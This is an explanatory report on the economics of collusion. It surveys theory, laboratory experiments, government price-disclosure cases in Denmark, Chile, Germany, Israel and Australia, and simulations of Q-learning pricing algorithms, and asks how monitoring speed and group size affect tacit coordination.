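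In a numerical example with an interest rate of 10 per cent, firms that adjust 100 times a year can earn at most 1.5 per cent more than without collusion, compared with 12.5 per cent more if they shared the monopoly profit. The firms do best at an intermediate speed, because very slow responses make cheating too profitable and very fast ones cause too many false alarms.

This is surprising, because the firms have plenty of information. In a version of the model where prices are correlated over time, Sannikov and Skrzypacz plot the price with and without collusion, and the two lines are easy to tell apart. But reviewing only the average price once a month would not sustain collusion, because the firms would still see the daily prices. After two weeks of high prices, a firm would know that it was likely to pass the review and could safely produce more. After two weeks of low prices, it would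 cut back, but its rival would cut back too, so the firm would bear only part of the cost of avoiding a price war. Each firm can foresee this, so each overproduces from the first day of the month.

The firms cannot punish the likelier culprit here, because an extra tonne from either one has the same effect on the price. If one firm has to pay the other when the price is high, it has a reason to push the price down. So even side payments don't make collusion possible in the basic model, although they can if the firms have tight capacity limits. Sannikov and Skrzypacz say that the result extends to more than two firms.

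Collusion becomes possible again if useful information arrives late or at fixed intervals. For example, the firms could ignore the daily price and respond only to an independent industry survey. They would also choose to react at a moderate speed if each could verify the other's choice. But if each can choose its speed secretly, both will choose the fastest available and destroy the collusion. The same could happen to rivals who separately buy the quickest AI monitoring, or to pricing algorithms that react to noisy sales data.

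A cartel of producers of lysine, an amino acid used in animal feed, ran into a similar problem while trying to hold a target price. When the price fell, European executives blamed the American firm ADM, which was indeed overproducing, but an ADM executive answered that one could point a lot of fingers. The firms then talked and agreed that their trade association would collect each company's output every month, and that a company that had sold more than its allotment would have to buy lysine from those that had sold less. Sannikov and Skrzypacz point out that this replaced a continuous aggregate signal, the market price, with periodic figures for each firm. It also replaced the threat of a price war with a payment by the firm that oversold.

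The payments matter as much as the sales figures. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007) studied markets where prices are secret but each firm's sales are public. According to Sannikov and Skrzypacz, that study found that industry-wide price wars after a month of uneven sales do no better than competition, while arrangements that treat firms differently do better.

Frequent observation does less damage when evidence comes in separate events, as in the model of Pearce and colleagues. Suppose an invoice suggesting secret discounts leaks once every two months on average if every firm is honest, and once a month if one cheats. Cheating doubles the chance of a leak whether the firms check hourly or daily, so they can sustain some restraint by retaliating after a leak. If the events are instead good news, such as a clean audit that arrives more often when everyone is honest, the firms can only punish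 its absence. But most hours pass without news whether or not anyone cheats, so a firm that reacted hourly would punish honest rivals almost constantly. Sannikov and Skrzypacz report that cooperation is impossible in the good-news version when actions are frequent, at least if the parties always behave alike.

Some laboratory evidence suggests that noise removes the advantage of speed. In *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo had participants play a repeated quantity game with noisy prices and varied how long they had to wait before changing their output. Theory predicted that faster responses would help collusion up to a point and then hurt it. In the experiment, faster responses did not help collusion as they do under accurate monitoring.

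### When fuller information helps the cheat

Even perfectly accurate information can weaken restraint if it helps an actor choose when to cheat. *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2018) tries to explain why several recent cartels kept their members' actions and results private. It considers firms that divide up a market, so that each is a monopolist at home and stays out of the others' territories.

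Suppose that raiding a rival's territory earns €100,000 in a good month and €20,000 in a bad one, that the two are equally likely, and that retaliation costs the raider €80,000. A firm that cannot see its rival's sales expects a raid to earn €60,000, which is less than the cost of retaliation, so it does not raid. A firm that can see those sales waits for a good month, raids, and gains €20,000 after retaliation. The other firms would detect and punish the raid equally well in both cases, so the second firm profits only because it can choose when to raid.

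Sugaya and Wolitzky give conditions under which privacy is best for cartels of this kind, but their argument does not extend to every group. According to MIT News, they accept that some transparency helps firms collude. Privacy also helps little when the gain from cheating never changes or when everyone can already observe that gain, as with petrol stations that serve the same drivers.

How much a monitoring system discloses is separate from how much it detects. Giving every member full data on all the others improves detection, but it also helps each member plan a better deviation. Reporting only whether each member kept to its share preserves most of the deterrent and reveals much less about when cheating would be profitable.

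A related danger arises in bidding rings, where members choose who will win each contract and the others deliberately bid too high to win. If the others know the chosen winner's exact bid, any of them can take the contract by bidding slightly less. *The Value of Privacy in Cartels* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner, 2021) shows that the chosen winner can do better by picking its bid partly at random and keeping it secret. A member who tries to undercut that bid then risks losing the contract anyway. Kawai and colleagues find that a ring in the Japanese town of Kumatori worked in a way that fits this prediction.

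## How many people can coordinate in laboratory markets?

In a laboratory market, participants act as sellers for small amounts of real money. Experimenters can change the number of sellers while keeping the other rules the same, and can show each participant what every rival did. In most experiments, tacit coordination disappears once there are three or four sellers, which suggests that poor observation is not the only thing that stops larger groups from coordinating.

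### A limit that does not depend on cheating

The idea of a precise limit goes back to Selten's *A Simple Model of Imperfect Competition, Where 4 Are Few and 6 Are Many* (1973), which presents a theoretical model in three stages. First, each firm decides whether to join cartel negotiations, without knowing what the others will do. Those that join can then agree on a maximum output for each member. Finally, every firm chooses how much to produce. Members cannot break an agreement, so nobody has to watch for cheating.

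Firms are tempted to stay outside the cartel instead. Suppose all the firms together could earn €100 by restricting output. With the straight-line demand Selten assumes, a firm that stays out while all the others form a cartel earns €25, however many others there are, because it can produce more while they restrict output. With three firms, each earns €33 by joining, so all three join. With four, each earns €25 either way, and with six, each earns less than €17 by joining. Selten concludes that five is the dividing line between few and many. Better monitoring could not move that line, because the model already rules out cheating.

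### Two, three and four sellers

Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2001), in *Two are Few and Four are Many*, studied how many sellers can collude without forming a cartel. They reviewed earlier experiments in which sellers choose quantities, and ran new ones with two, three, four and five sellers under a common set of rules. Pairs showed some collusion. Groups of three tended to produce as much as in the one-shot equilibrium. Groups of four or five never colluded and usually produced at least that much. Some produced so much that the price fell almost to cost.

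In most later experiments, sellers also showed less restraint as their number grew, but even pairs did not always show restraint. In *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*, Hanaki and Masiliūnas (2021) found that over 20 rounds pairs produced 2 per cent more than in the one-shot equilibrium, and groups of four produced 30 per cent more.

Hanaki and Masiliūnas suspected that the rewards, not the number of people, were responsible. In their standard markets, the profit a pair could gain by moving from the one-shot equilibrium to full restraint was 89 per cent of what one seller could then gain by cheating. For four sellers, it was only 64 per cent. They therefore wrote new rules under which a seller's profit depended on the average output of its rivals instead of their total output, which kept the rewards the same for two, three and four sellers. Under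 these rules, average output was 98, 99 and 100 per cent of the one-shot equilibrium, respectively, so adding sellers made almost no difference.

This suggests that a smaller reward for restraint explains much of the usual effect of the number of sellers. It is weaker evidence that the number has no effect of its own, because even pairs hardly held back under the new rules, so extra sellers had little restraint to reduce. Individual choices did differ by group size. Sellers in pairs chose an output closer to full restraint than to the one-shot equilibrium in an average of 5.8 of the 20 rounds, compared with 3.0 in groups of four.

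The labels on the choices changed behaviour more than adding two rivals did. Half the participants under the new rules used a scale on which higher numbers meant more output, and the other half used the reverse. Many favoured the round number 10, which stood for slightly more than the equilibrium output on the first scale and slightly less on the second. Average output was lower on the second scale by about 9 per cent of the equilibrium level. The number 10 served as an arbitrary focal point, although participants may simply have liked round numbers and not have been trying to coordinate.

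In some markets, theory predicts that prices rise with the number of sellers. If some buyers compare prices and others don't, a seller with many rivals has little chance of winning the buyers who compare, and may do better by charging the rest more. Orzen (2007), in *Counterintuitive number effects in experimental oligopolies*, tested a market where one-shot theory makes this prediction. Prices followed it when participants kept meeting new rivals. When participants kept the same rivals, pairs charged much more than they did with new rivals, while groups of four charged about the same. By the end, pairs with fixed rivals charged more than groups of four.

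Orzen's comparison isolates tacit coordination better than comparing price levels does, because sellers can retaliate only against rivals they will meet again. The chance to retaliate raised prices substantially in markets with two sellers but hardly at all in markets with four.

### Watching rivals every four seconds

Groups of four may only need more time to coordinate. *From Imitation to Collusion* (Oechssler, Roomets and Roth, 2015) had groups of two and four play 1,200 periods of four seconds each. After every period, a chart showed each seller's output and profit in its own colour. Participants therefore had accurate information about each rival and could respond within seconds.

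In an earlier experiment of the same length, both pairs and groups of three gradually became more collusive. Oechssler and colleagues found the same for pairs. Three of their six pairs settled at the output that maximised their joint profit, and the other three stayed near the one-shot equilibrium. The screen counted down the remaining periods, so the successful pairs limited their output even though they knew when the experiment would end. In theory, a known end date rules out such restraint.

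None of the six groups of four became permanently collusive. Their output fell for about 600 periods, then leveled off above the one-shot equilibrium. One group came close to full restraint around period 800 but later abandoned it. In the last 400 periods, sellers in groups of four earned an average of 222 units per period, compared with 392 in the one-shot equilibrium and 613 under full restraint. More time may therefore raise the limit from two sellers to three, but it did not raise it to four in these groups.

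Seeing rivals' profits may even have made sellers compete harder. When every seller receives the same price, the one that produces the most earns the most, as long as the price is above cost. A seller that copies its most profitable rival is therefore copying the one that produces the most. The table shows what can happen among four sellers in a market like the one Oechssler and colleagues used, where the price is 100 minus total output and each unit costs 1 to produce.

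| What the sellers produce | Profit of the largest producer | Profit of each other seller |
|---|---|---|
| All produce 12 | 612 | 612 |
| One raises its output to 20 | 860 | 516 |
| The others copy it | 380 | 380 |
| One raises its output to 24 | 360 | 300 |
| The others copy it | 72 | 72 |

The second increase reduces profit even for the seller that makes it, from 380 to 360. But that seller still earns more than its rivals, so they copy it. According to Oechssler and colleagues, a theoretical paper from 1997 predicted that imitation would produce very competitive markets, and several experiments have since confirmed this. In their own experiment, imitation was especially tempting because they did not tell participants how profits depended on output. Managers who understand their market have less reason to copy the most profitable competitor.

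The information a monitoring system displays therefore matters, as does its speed. Ranking competitors by profit may encourage sellers to copy a successful cheat, which ends restraint. A system that reports only whether each seller kept to the common standard would not show them which cheats had profited.

### What a minute of talking adds

In *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, Fonseca and Normann (2012) studied a version of the price game with two, four, six and eight sellers. Buyers would pay up to 100, production cost nothing and the seller with the lowest price took the whole market. After each period, everyone saw every price. The participants first played 29 periods without communicating. They then played another 24 with the same rivals and could exchange typed messages for one minute before each period, but any promises they made were not binding.

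| Sellers | Average selling price in silence | Average selling price with talk | With talk, chance of returning to 100 in the next period after the price fell below 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 94 | 19% |
| 4 | 6 | 81 | 9% |
| 6 | 3 | 65 | 4% |
| 8 | 1 | 55 | 1% |

After the first 20 periods of each phase, the game had a five-in-six chance of continuing after each period. If that chance serves as the discount factor, the critical number is six. Groups of four should therefore have been able to sustain a high price, but without talking, their prices fell close to zero. When participants could talk, even groups of eight averaged a price of 55, although their prices were falling and averaged 39 in the last five periods.

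Sellers in the silent groups did try to raise prices. In markets with eight sellers, they set an average price of 29, but the lowest price was usually close to 1. Fonseca and Normann attribute the high prices to signalling, which they saw more often in larger groups. But signalling fails if even one seller ignores it.

Participants used the minute of talk to agree on a pricing scheme and settle conflicts. The talk did not improve monitoring, since every price was already visible, and it did not change the profit from cheating. The silent groups of four must therefore have lacked a common plan, or confidence that the others would follow it, rather than information about their rivals.

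Talking also helped some groups of four keep prices high for a while after it stopped. Fonseca and Normann let six other such groups talk in the first phase, then had them play in silence. Their average price in the silent phase was 67, compared with 6 in the groups that had not yet talked. Practice does not explain the difference, because groups that stayed silent throughout averaged only 3 in the first phase and 6 in the second. The size of the effect is uncertain because each condition had only six groups and the groups differed widely. Prices also drifted down after the talking ended.

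Talk raised the price most in groups of four, by 75 points, compared with 43 in pairs and 54 in groups of eight. Pairs needed it less, and larger groups found it harder to keep their agreements. This fits the larger size of prosecuted cartels, but it also suggests that agreements in large groups are fragile. Even when they could talk before every period, groups of eight almost never returned straight to the full price once it had collapsed (last column of the table).

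### Punishing one seller

Sellers in these markets could normally punish a deviator only by cutting their prices or producing more, which hurt all their rivals. *Collusion among many firms* (Roux and Thöni, 2015) is the closest laboratory test of whether a group does better when it can punish the deviator alone. Roux and Thöni compared quantity-setting markets of two, four, six and eight sellers, with and without the option to punish a particular seller.

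Targeted punishment increased restraint in markets of every size. Beyond two sellers, its effect grew with the number of sellers, which Roux and Thöni see as a possible reversal of the usual view that small groups collude more easily. Hanaki and Masiliūnas report that, without targeted punishment, Roux and Thöni found the usual pattern of restraint weakening as the group grows. Larger groups therefore had more room to improve, so a larger effect need not mean that eight sellers showed more restraint than four. The result is still hard to reconcile with any fixed limit of two or three sellers, and it suggests that attribution can help larger groups considerably if they can act on it.

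Outside the laboratory, a punished firm may retaliate, and two firms that begin by punishing each other selectively could easily end up in a general price war. Researchers have studied such retaliation in public goods games, where each participant decides how much to contribute to a project that benefits the whole group. Kamei and Tabero (2025), in *Motivations behind Peer-to-Peer (Counter-)Punishment in Public Goods Games*, note that letting members punish one another often fails to make the group better off when those punished can strike back. In their own experiment, punishment had only modest effects, whether individuals or teams of three made the decisions.

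### How much the laboratory limit tells us

The exact limit of two or three sellers probably does not hold in real industries. Sonntag and Zizzo (2014) call this a "collusion puzzle", because laboratory collusion breaks down with three or more firms, while larger numbers of real firms seem to collude tacitly. They offer one possible explanation from their own experiment, in which firms could increase collusion by delegating production decisions to middle managers who deferred to authority.

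The participants in most of these experiments were also students playing for little money, such as the roughly £14 for an hour that they earned in Fonseca and Normann's markets. Participants were strangers who usually played a few dozen rounds, whereas managers may spend years learning how their rivals respond. Business experience could also change the effect of group size. Hanaki and Masiliūnas cite an experiment in which pairs colluded more often than groups of three, but the difference was not statistically significant among managers.

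These weaknesses affect the exact number more than they affect comparisons between groups playing under the same conditions. Groups of four that saw every rival's price, or every rival's output and profit, still competed hard. Letting sellers talk raised prices sharply, though it gave them no better view of what their rivals had done. Targeted punishment increased restraint most in the larger markets. So trust, a common standard and a usable punishment seem to matter more than even better observation when groups can already observe one another well.

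AI monitoring could make a bigger difference where rivals have little information about one another. None of these experiments on group size tested this directly by starting large groups with poor information and then improving it.

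## What happened when real markets became easier to watch?

Governments have several times made prices public in markets where sellers could not see one another's prices well, which is roughly the change the laboratory experiments left out. They usually wanted to help buyers find bargains. Prices fell in some of these markets and rose in others.

### Danish concrete

Danish makers of ready-mixed concrete used to post list prices and give individual customers confidential discounts averaging more than a quarter of the list price. The Danish competition authority suspected that this secrecy protected the sellers. In October 1993 it decided to collect invoice prices from 18 plants in three regions and publish each plant's figures about once a quarter. Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997), in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*, found that average prices rose 15 to 20 per cent within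 a year of the first publication, while general inflation was 1 to 2 per cent.

The rise was steepest around the Danish city of Aarhus. Mixed concrete keeps for only about two hours, so distant plants cannot compete, and four plants with three owners supplied nearly the whole local market. Their prices had varied by up to 30 per cent around the average. Between the authority's first release of figures in April 1994 and its second in early July, those prices rose by 20 to 25 per cent. They later settled within 2 to 4 per cent of their average, and the largest discounts disappeared.

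Albaek and colleagues had no comparison group, because the authority would not release its earlier data and they knew of no prices from other regions. Instead, they tried to rule out other causes. Construction was recovering, and concrete output grew by almost 20 per cent in 1994. But in 1987, when output was more than 50 per cent higher, the plants had used only about 41 per cent of their production capacity, so a capacity shortage is unlikely. The price of cement, the main ingredient, fell. Publication is therefore the most likely cause of the jump, though the recovery may have contributed. The authority stopped publishing prices in 1996, after concluding that actual prices had moved closer to list prices only by rising.

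The published figures were about three months old and covered only the first month of each quarter, so a discount given in the second or third month would not have appeared. They were evidently still enough for three owners, and in the benchmark a group that small can tolerate a response lag of years. Before publication, the Aarhus firms seem to have lacked reliable evidence about each named rival. The figures provided it without any gain in speed that would matter to the formula.

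Here, the same three owners coordinated more firmly. Copenhagen, with about 14 plants, comes closer to a test of a larger group, and prices there rose much less. However, the authority sampled only half of those plants, so the smaller increase could be due to the number of sellers or to the incomplete monitoring.

### Chile's petrol website

In March 2012, the Chilean government opened a website showing the price at every petrol station in the Santiago region. Stations had to report each change within 15 minutes. The rest of the country joined over the next four months. Luco (2018), in *Who Benefits from Information Disclosure?*, used this staggered start to compare cities already on the website with cities not yet on it. Stations' margins rose by about 9 per cent on average, and most of the increase had appeared within a month of the last regions joining.

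Luco explains the result with a model of two stations. The stations can sustain higher prices when they notice a rival's price cut sooner, but only lower prices when a larger share of drivers know the prices. If stations start using a new website sooner than drivers do, prices rise at first and fall later as more drivers use it.

The pattern across Chile fits this account. Luco measured how often people near each station searched for prices on a smartphone app. Margins were lower where people searched a lot than where they searched moderately. Margins rose by about 12 per cent in the poorest areas and fell by about 4 per cent in the richest, where people searched more. Stations in both kinds of area had gained the same view of their rivals, so buyers probably account for the difference. This is still a correlation, and the app data do not separate drivers from station managers checking on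 competitors.

The increase in margins also did not vary significantly with the number of stations nearby, though the estimated increase was slightly smaller where there were more. This may not mean that disclosure helped large local groups coordinate as well as small ones, because every station in Luco's sample carried one of four brands. Many of the stations were independently owned, but Luco suggests that the parent companies may have offset the effect of having more local rivals. Ten stations in one district might then amount to four decision-makers.

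### Where disclosure lowered prices

Germany introduced almost the same policy in September 2013 and got the opposite result. Since then, its roughly 14,600 stations have had to report every price change in real time, and apps pass the prices on to drivers. *Whom to Inform about Prices?* (Montag, Sagimuldina and Winter, 2023) compared German stations with French ones, whose prices had been public since 2007. Disclosure lowered petrol prices by about 2.7 per cent and diesel by about 1.8 per cent.

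In Germany, the new data informed drivers much more than it informed sellers. Before the policy, the large oil companies already required stations under their brands to check local competitors' prices several times a day, while drivers had only a few little-used apps that relied on other drivers' reports.

The gap between the two fuels supports this explanation. Diesel drivers covered almost twice as many kilometres a year as petrol drivers and already followed prices more closely, so fewer of them were uninformed before disclosure. The same stations sell both fuels, so the gap is hard to attribute to differences among sellers. The fall in prices was largest in the first five months and then shrank to between 1 and 2 per cent. Prices fell further where local radio stations began to announce the cheapest places to fill up, so the effect may have shrunk partly because drivers' attention faded.

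Other estimates for Germany mostly agree. Horvath's *Germany's Market Transparency Unit for Fuels* found that margins at 6,834 stations fell by one to two cents a litre. *New Evidence on Price Effects of Transparency Regulations in European Fuel Markets* (Bernhardt, Breiderhoff and Dewenter, 2025) found that prices fell by two to three cents. Some comparisons with other European countries have also found a price rise, although Montag and colleagues found a fall when they used 26 EU countries as the comparison group instead of France. Bernhardt and colleagues found no notable effect of disclosure in France. In Austria, they found that disclosure cancelled out an earlier price cut and left petrol more expensive.

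*Price Uncertainty and Market Power in Retail Gasoline* describes signs on an Italian motorway that showed drivers the prices at the next four stations. The new information was aimed only at buyers. Luco cites research on such signs in which margins fell by 20 per cent.

In Israel, buyers benefited even though few of them looked anything up. Since May 2015, supermarket chains have had to publish online the price of every item in every shop. Ater and Rigbi (2019), in *Price Transparency, Media and Informative Advertising*, studied five chains that together had 63 per cent of supermarket sales in 2011. They used four comparison groups:

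- the same products in the chains' online shops, where prices were already visible
- other products in the same supermarkets whose prices a consumer council already publicised
- similar products in drugstores, which were exempt from the rule
- similar products in small grocery shops, also exempt

Prices fell by 4 to 5 per cent more in the supermarkets than in the comparison groups, whichever group Ater and Rigbi used.

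Shoppers seldom visited the price-comparison websites, but journalists used the data to compare hundreds of items across the chains, and the discount chains quoted these surveys in their advertisements. A chain could now gain customers by having low prices and a credible source to prove it. Prices fell most at previously expensive chains and in shops with little local competition.

Each Israeli chain also began to charge the same prices in all its branches, which should have made it easier for rivals to watch, but prices still fell. One possible reason is that supermarkets sell thousands of products, so five chains that wanted to avoid undercutting each other would have found it hard to settle on a common standard without talking. In Aarhus, by contrast, builders buying concrete could see the same figures as the sellers, but no seller seems to have used them to advertise a lower price.

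### Eight years of perfect monitoring in Perth

Since January 2001, petrol retailers in Perth, Western Australia, have set prices under rules that closely resemble the benchmark model. Each station must submit its next day's price by 2 pm and charge it for 24 hours. Rivals therefore choose at the same time, and each can then see every price in the city. Byrne and de Roos (2019), in *Learning to Coordinate*, studied 14 years of these prices. BP ran about 22 per cent of the stations from 2005, and Caltex, Coles and Woolworths ran 14 to 16 per cent each. Independents owned most of the remaining third.

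Prices in Perth moved in cycles, jumping by about 11 cents a litre and then falling day by day as stations undercut one another. For the first eight years, the jumps came on different days of the week and the cuts varied in size. By 2012, most of the big firms' stations raised prices on Thursdays and then cut them by exactly two cents a day.

In April 2009, BP began raising its prices every Wednesday, and the other retailers followed on Thursday. In August, Caltex moved its increase to Friday, and the rest followed. BP kept to Wednesday for four more months, which left its stations 10 to 15 per cent more expensive than their rivals for two days each week. It then gave up the Wednesday increases, and the price cycle became unstable.

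In March 2010, BP skipped one Wednesday price increase and raised its prices on Thursday instead. Caltex, Coles and Woolworths all moved to Thursday the following week, while a smaller set of BP stations went back to leading on Wednesdays. BP skipped its Wednesday increase six more times before August 2012, apparently to find out whether the others would move without a lead. Coles and Woolworths did not raise their prices on Thursday the first time, but they did on later occasions. BP also cut the number of stations that led from most of its network to ten or fewer, which made signalling cheaper, and after August 2012 it no longer led.

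Under the two-cent rule, Thursday's price determined prices for the rest of the week. Perth's average margin was 4.9 cents a litre before March 2010 and 10.0 cents afterwards. Margins were also rising elsewhere in Australia, but relative to other cities, Perth's rose by 1.0 to 3.5 cents, or 19 to 64 per cent, depending on the period and method. These figures measure the effect of the new pattern but cannot measure the effect of disclosure, because the price records begin when disclosure did.

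Perfect monitoring achieved little by itself in Perth. The retailers had it for eight years before they found a common pattern, and then they needed more than three years of trial and error and a leader willing to lose sales. Byrne and de Roos cannot rule out that the firms also spoke to one another. If they did not, the pattern gave everyone a simple standard to follow, as the minute of talk did in the laboratory.

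The coordinating group remained small. After 2010, price cycles appeared at 88 per cent of the stations run by oil companies and supermarkets, but at only 38 per cent of independent stations. Gull, an independent chain, gradually adopted the two-cent cuts between 2010 and 2013. The group may therefore have grown from four firms to five, and the arrangement survived even though many stations stayed outside it. This kind of coordination did not require a government website. Tveito (2019), in *Coordination and price leadership in an unregulated environment*, found that Norway's largest petrol chain led its rivals to a more profitable pattern in a market without price regulation.

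### Faster data in Melbourne

In Melbourne, six petrol retailers subscribed to Informed Sources, a private platform that showed them one another's prices at every station in near real time. Drivers did not have this data. The arrangement resembles a group of rivals each buying good AI monitoring. UNSW BusinessThink's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits* reports a talk by the economist David Byrne, who found that the retailers took about five years to settle on a new pricing pattern, which raised margins by roughly 30 per cent.

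When the firms could see each other's prices by the hour, they had more to disagree about, including how quickly to follow a price increase. BP and Coles raised their prices first, and Woolworths waited a few hours before following, winning customers in the meantime. The leaders tolerated a short delay in exchange for Woolworths' cooperation. When it waited too long, they let prices collapse, once to below the wholesale price for four weeks. The dispute led to 18 months of instability. *Negotiating Coordination*, the study behind the talk, finds that the firms also learned from these price wars which terms their rivals would accept.

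Byrne argued that Perth reached its new pattern more quickly and smoothly because a price fixed for 24 hours leaves no room for bargaining over hours. But Perth's transition also took more than three years, so the difference in speed is modest, and two cities are a small sample. Still, the bargaining in Melbourne is a reason to doubt that faster observation always makes coordination easier, since it can reveal small advantages that firms then fight over.

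The Australian competition authority took Informed Sources to court, and Coles left the platform under the settlement. Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, found that competition in Melbourne became softer after Coles lost access to its rivals' data. They argue that a firm that cannot react to each move by its rivals is in effect committed to its own price, and that this commitment leads to higher margins.

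A rule that makes prices more predictable might draw smaller sellers into tacit coordination too. Germany restricted fuel price increases in April 2026. The Düsseldorf Institute for Competition Economics (DICE 2026) reports that petrol margins then rose by about six cents a litre, and by more at small chains and independents than at large chains. ZEW (2026), the Mannheim research institute that carried out the study with DICE, notes that predictable prices could help sellers coordinate tacitly but could also help drivers time their purchases. The study compared only the two weeks before the change with the two weeks after it, in a volatile oil market, so it is too early to say whether the small sellers had joined in any tacit coordination or just raised their prices while they could.

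### How many members do real cartels have?

The prosecuted European cartels that Davies and Olczak examined had six members on average, more than the two or three sellers who can coordinate silently in a laboratory. Cartel members can and do talk to each other. Byrne mentioned a petrol cartel in Quebec whose members made up to 65 phone calls in a day to carry out a single price increase. Australian petrol cartels in the 1990s needed 40 to 45 calls.

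A trade association can do part of this work by collecting every member's figures, but only if the figures are true. Albaek and colleagues consider why the Danish concrete makers' association had not gathered prices itself years before the authority did. They point out that a firm that has reason to give secret discounts also has reason to misreport them, so the association would have needed a costly system of checks. They add that the authority would probably have objected.

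The lysine producers backed their monthly reports with an agreed penalty for overselling, and Quebec's thousands of maple syrup producers face inspections and legal sanctions. Software that reads invoices, shipping records or posted prices could replace some of the reporting and checking in such arrangements, but not the agreed quotas, the meetings or the penalties.

Prosecuted cartels are also a biased sample, because they include only cartels that the authorities found. Suppose there are 100 cartels with three members and 100 with twelve, that all of them last ten years, and that each member has a 2 per cent chance each year of exposing its cartel. The authorities would learn of about 45 of the small cartels and 91 of the large ones. The detected cartels would have nine members on average, compared with 7.5 for all 200 cartels.

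The bias can also go in the opposite direction. A large group that falls apart after a few weeks may leave too little evidence for a prosecution, and a large cartel that audits its members well may hold together without giving any of them a reason to confess. Purely tacit coordination hardly appears in these counts, because prosecutors usually look for an agreement. Byrne and de Roos found the pattern in Perth only because they had every station's price for every day.

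The disclosure studies also have a selection problem. Governments tend to publish prices where they already suspect that a few sellers face too little competition, as in Danish concrete and German petrol. Even in markets with thousands of petrol stations, a handful of companies set or influenced many of the prices. The rise in margins in Aarhus or Chile is therefore evidence about groups of three or four sellers. None of these markets began with thirty independent sellers who could not see one another's prices.

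## Do pricing algorithms coordinate in larger groups?

Pricing algorithms can monitor every rival, respond within minutes and repeat the same game far more often than any laboratory participant. In simulations, groups of three or four algorithms earn profits well above the competitive level, which most human groups of that size fail to do without communicating. The best field evidence covers groups of two or three petrol stations, where margins rose only if every station used a pricing algorithm.

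### How an algorithm learns to retaliate

Suppose software sets the price at one of two neighbouring petrol stations and starts with no information about how drivers behave or what the other station will do. It keeps a table with a row for every pair of prices the stations might have charged yesterday and a column for every price it could charge today. Each cell contains an estimate of the immediate and later profit from charging that price after that pair. At first the software chooses prices at random. Each day it updates the estimate for the choice it just made, and it gradually chooses the price with the highest estimate more often.

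Computer scientists call this method Q-learning. With typical settings, the correction is

new estimate = 0.85 × old estimate + 0.15 × (today's profit + 0.95 × best estimate in tomorrow's row).

The last term lets the software learn about retaliation. A price cut earns a good profit today, but if the other station usually answers with a low price, tomorrow's row will contain only low estimates, so the software lowers its estimate for cutting the price. The other station's software fills in its own table the same way. It may find that a low price works best just after a rival's cut, because that price wins back customers and soon leads both stations back to a high one.

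*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether such algorithms learn this. Each algorithm could choose among 15 prices, from slightly below the one-shot equilibrium to slightly above the monopoly price, and remembered only the previous period. The products differed a little, so a price cut attracted some but not all of the rivals' customers. The researchers ran each version of the market 1,000 times, each time until the algorithms' strategies had stayed the same for 100,000 periods.

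They measured the result by the profit gain,

Δ = (average profit − one-shot equilibrium profit) / (monopoly profit − one-shot equilibrium profit),

which is 0 under ordinary competition and 100 per cent under full collusion. Two algorithms reached 85 per cent on average.

High profits alone do not prove coordination, since badly trained software might charge too much because it has not learned that undercutting is profitable. Calvano and colleagues therefore forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single period. In a typical case, both algorithms had been charging 1.78 for a product that cost 1 to make. The other algorithm lowered its price to about 1.54 in the next period, and both usually returned to their old prices within five to seven periods. The forced cut reduced the first algorithm's discounted profit by 3 to 4 per cent on average and was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent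 of cases.

The algorithms also competed when retaliation could not work. When δ was 0.35, later losses mattered little, and the profit gain fell to 16 per cent. Algorithms with no memory of past prices, which cannot respond to a price cut, earned little more than the competitive profit.

### From two sellers to four

The profit gain fell from 85 per cent with two sellers to 64 per cent with three and 56 per cent with four. In Fonseca and Normann's markets, prices fell almost to zero when groups of four people could not communicate. The comparison is loose, because the cheapest seller in those markets took every buyer, and the participants played a few dozen periods while the algorithms played hundreds of thousands. Calvano and colleagues also cite two experiments in which three or four people coordinated about as well as the algorithms.

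The algorithms had a discount factor (δ) of 0.95, high enough in principle for even thirty sellers to sustain the monopoly price, so impatience does not explain the decline. According to Calvano and colleagues, two sellers in this market need a δ of about 0.4. The same calculation gives about 0.56 for four sellers, 0.75 for ten and 0.89 for thirty.

However, larger groups are harder for an algorithm to learn about. It has to try each cell in its table many times, and the table has 3,375 cells with two sellers, more than 750,000 with four, and 8.6 trillion with ten. The table grows this fast because the algorithm sees each rival separately, which in theory also makes coordination in larger groups possible. When Calvano and colleagues let three sellers experiment more, the profit gain rose from 64 to about 75 per cent, so part of the apparent effect of group size came from too little experimentation.

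Differences between sellers reduced coordination less than economists usually expect. When one of two sellers could produce at half the other's cost, the profit gain was still 76 per cent. Turnover had a larger effect. In markets where one seller entered and left at random, staying for 1,000 periods or longer on average, the profit gain fell below 60 per cent and undercutting was often profitable. Larger groups are likely to have more turnover.

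### When algorithms see only the market price

A follow-up by Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues (2021), *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring*, tested algorithms that could not observe their rivals' choices. The algorithms set quantities and saw only a fluctuating market price, as in Green and Porter's model.

The algorithms learned to start a price war, each producing more, whenever the price fell, whether a rival had overproduced or demand was weak. They stored only the last price, so they could not track how long a war had lasted, but they learned to end it gradually. Each response was mild enough for the price to rise a little, which made the next response milder, until they were back at their restricted output.

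| Sellers | Profit gain when algorithms set prices and see every rival's price | Profit gain when they set quantities and see only the market price |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | 76% |
| 3 | 64% | 73% |
| 4 | 56% | 67% |

The second column falls more slowly as the group grows, although in theory a single market price should become a less useful signal. One likely reason is that the algorithm's learning table stays small. An algorithm that tracks only the market price needs 555 cells with two sellers and, on the same grid, roughly 1,000 with four. A seller also gains less from overproducing than from undercutting, so the difference between the columns does not show that hiding rivals' individual choices helps coordination.

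A fairer comparison changes only what the algorithms can see. Two algorithms in the quantity game had a profit gain of 80 per cent when they could see each other's output and 76 per cent when they saw only the price. When Calzolari and colleagues made demand much more volatile, the figures were 84 and 72 per cent. Seeing the rival's output therefore raised the profit gain for these pairs by between 4 and 12 percentage points, and most of the collusion remained without it.

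### Slow learning and unfamiliar rivals

With medium settings, the algorithms of Calvano and colleagues needed 850,000 periods on average to settle. Two petrol stations that changed their prices every hour would need 97 years. But the profit gain starts to rise much earlier, and firms can train their software in a simulation before using it.

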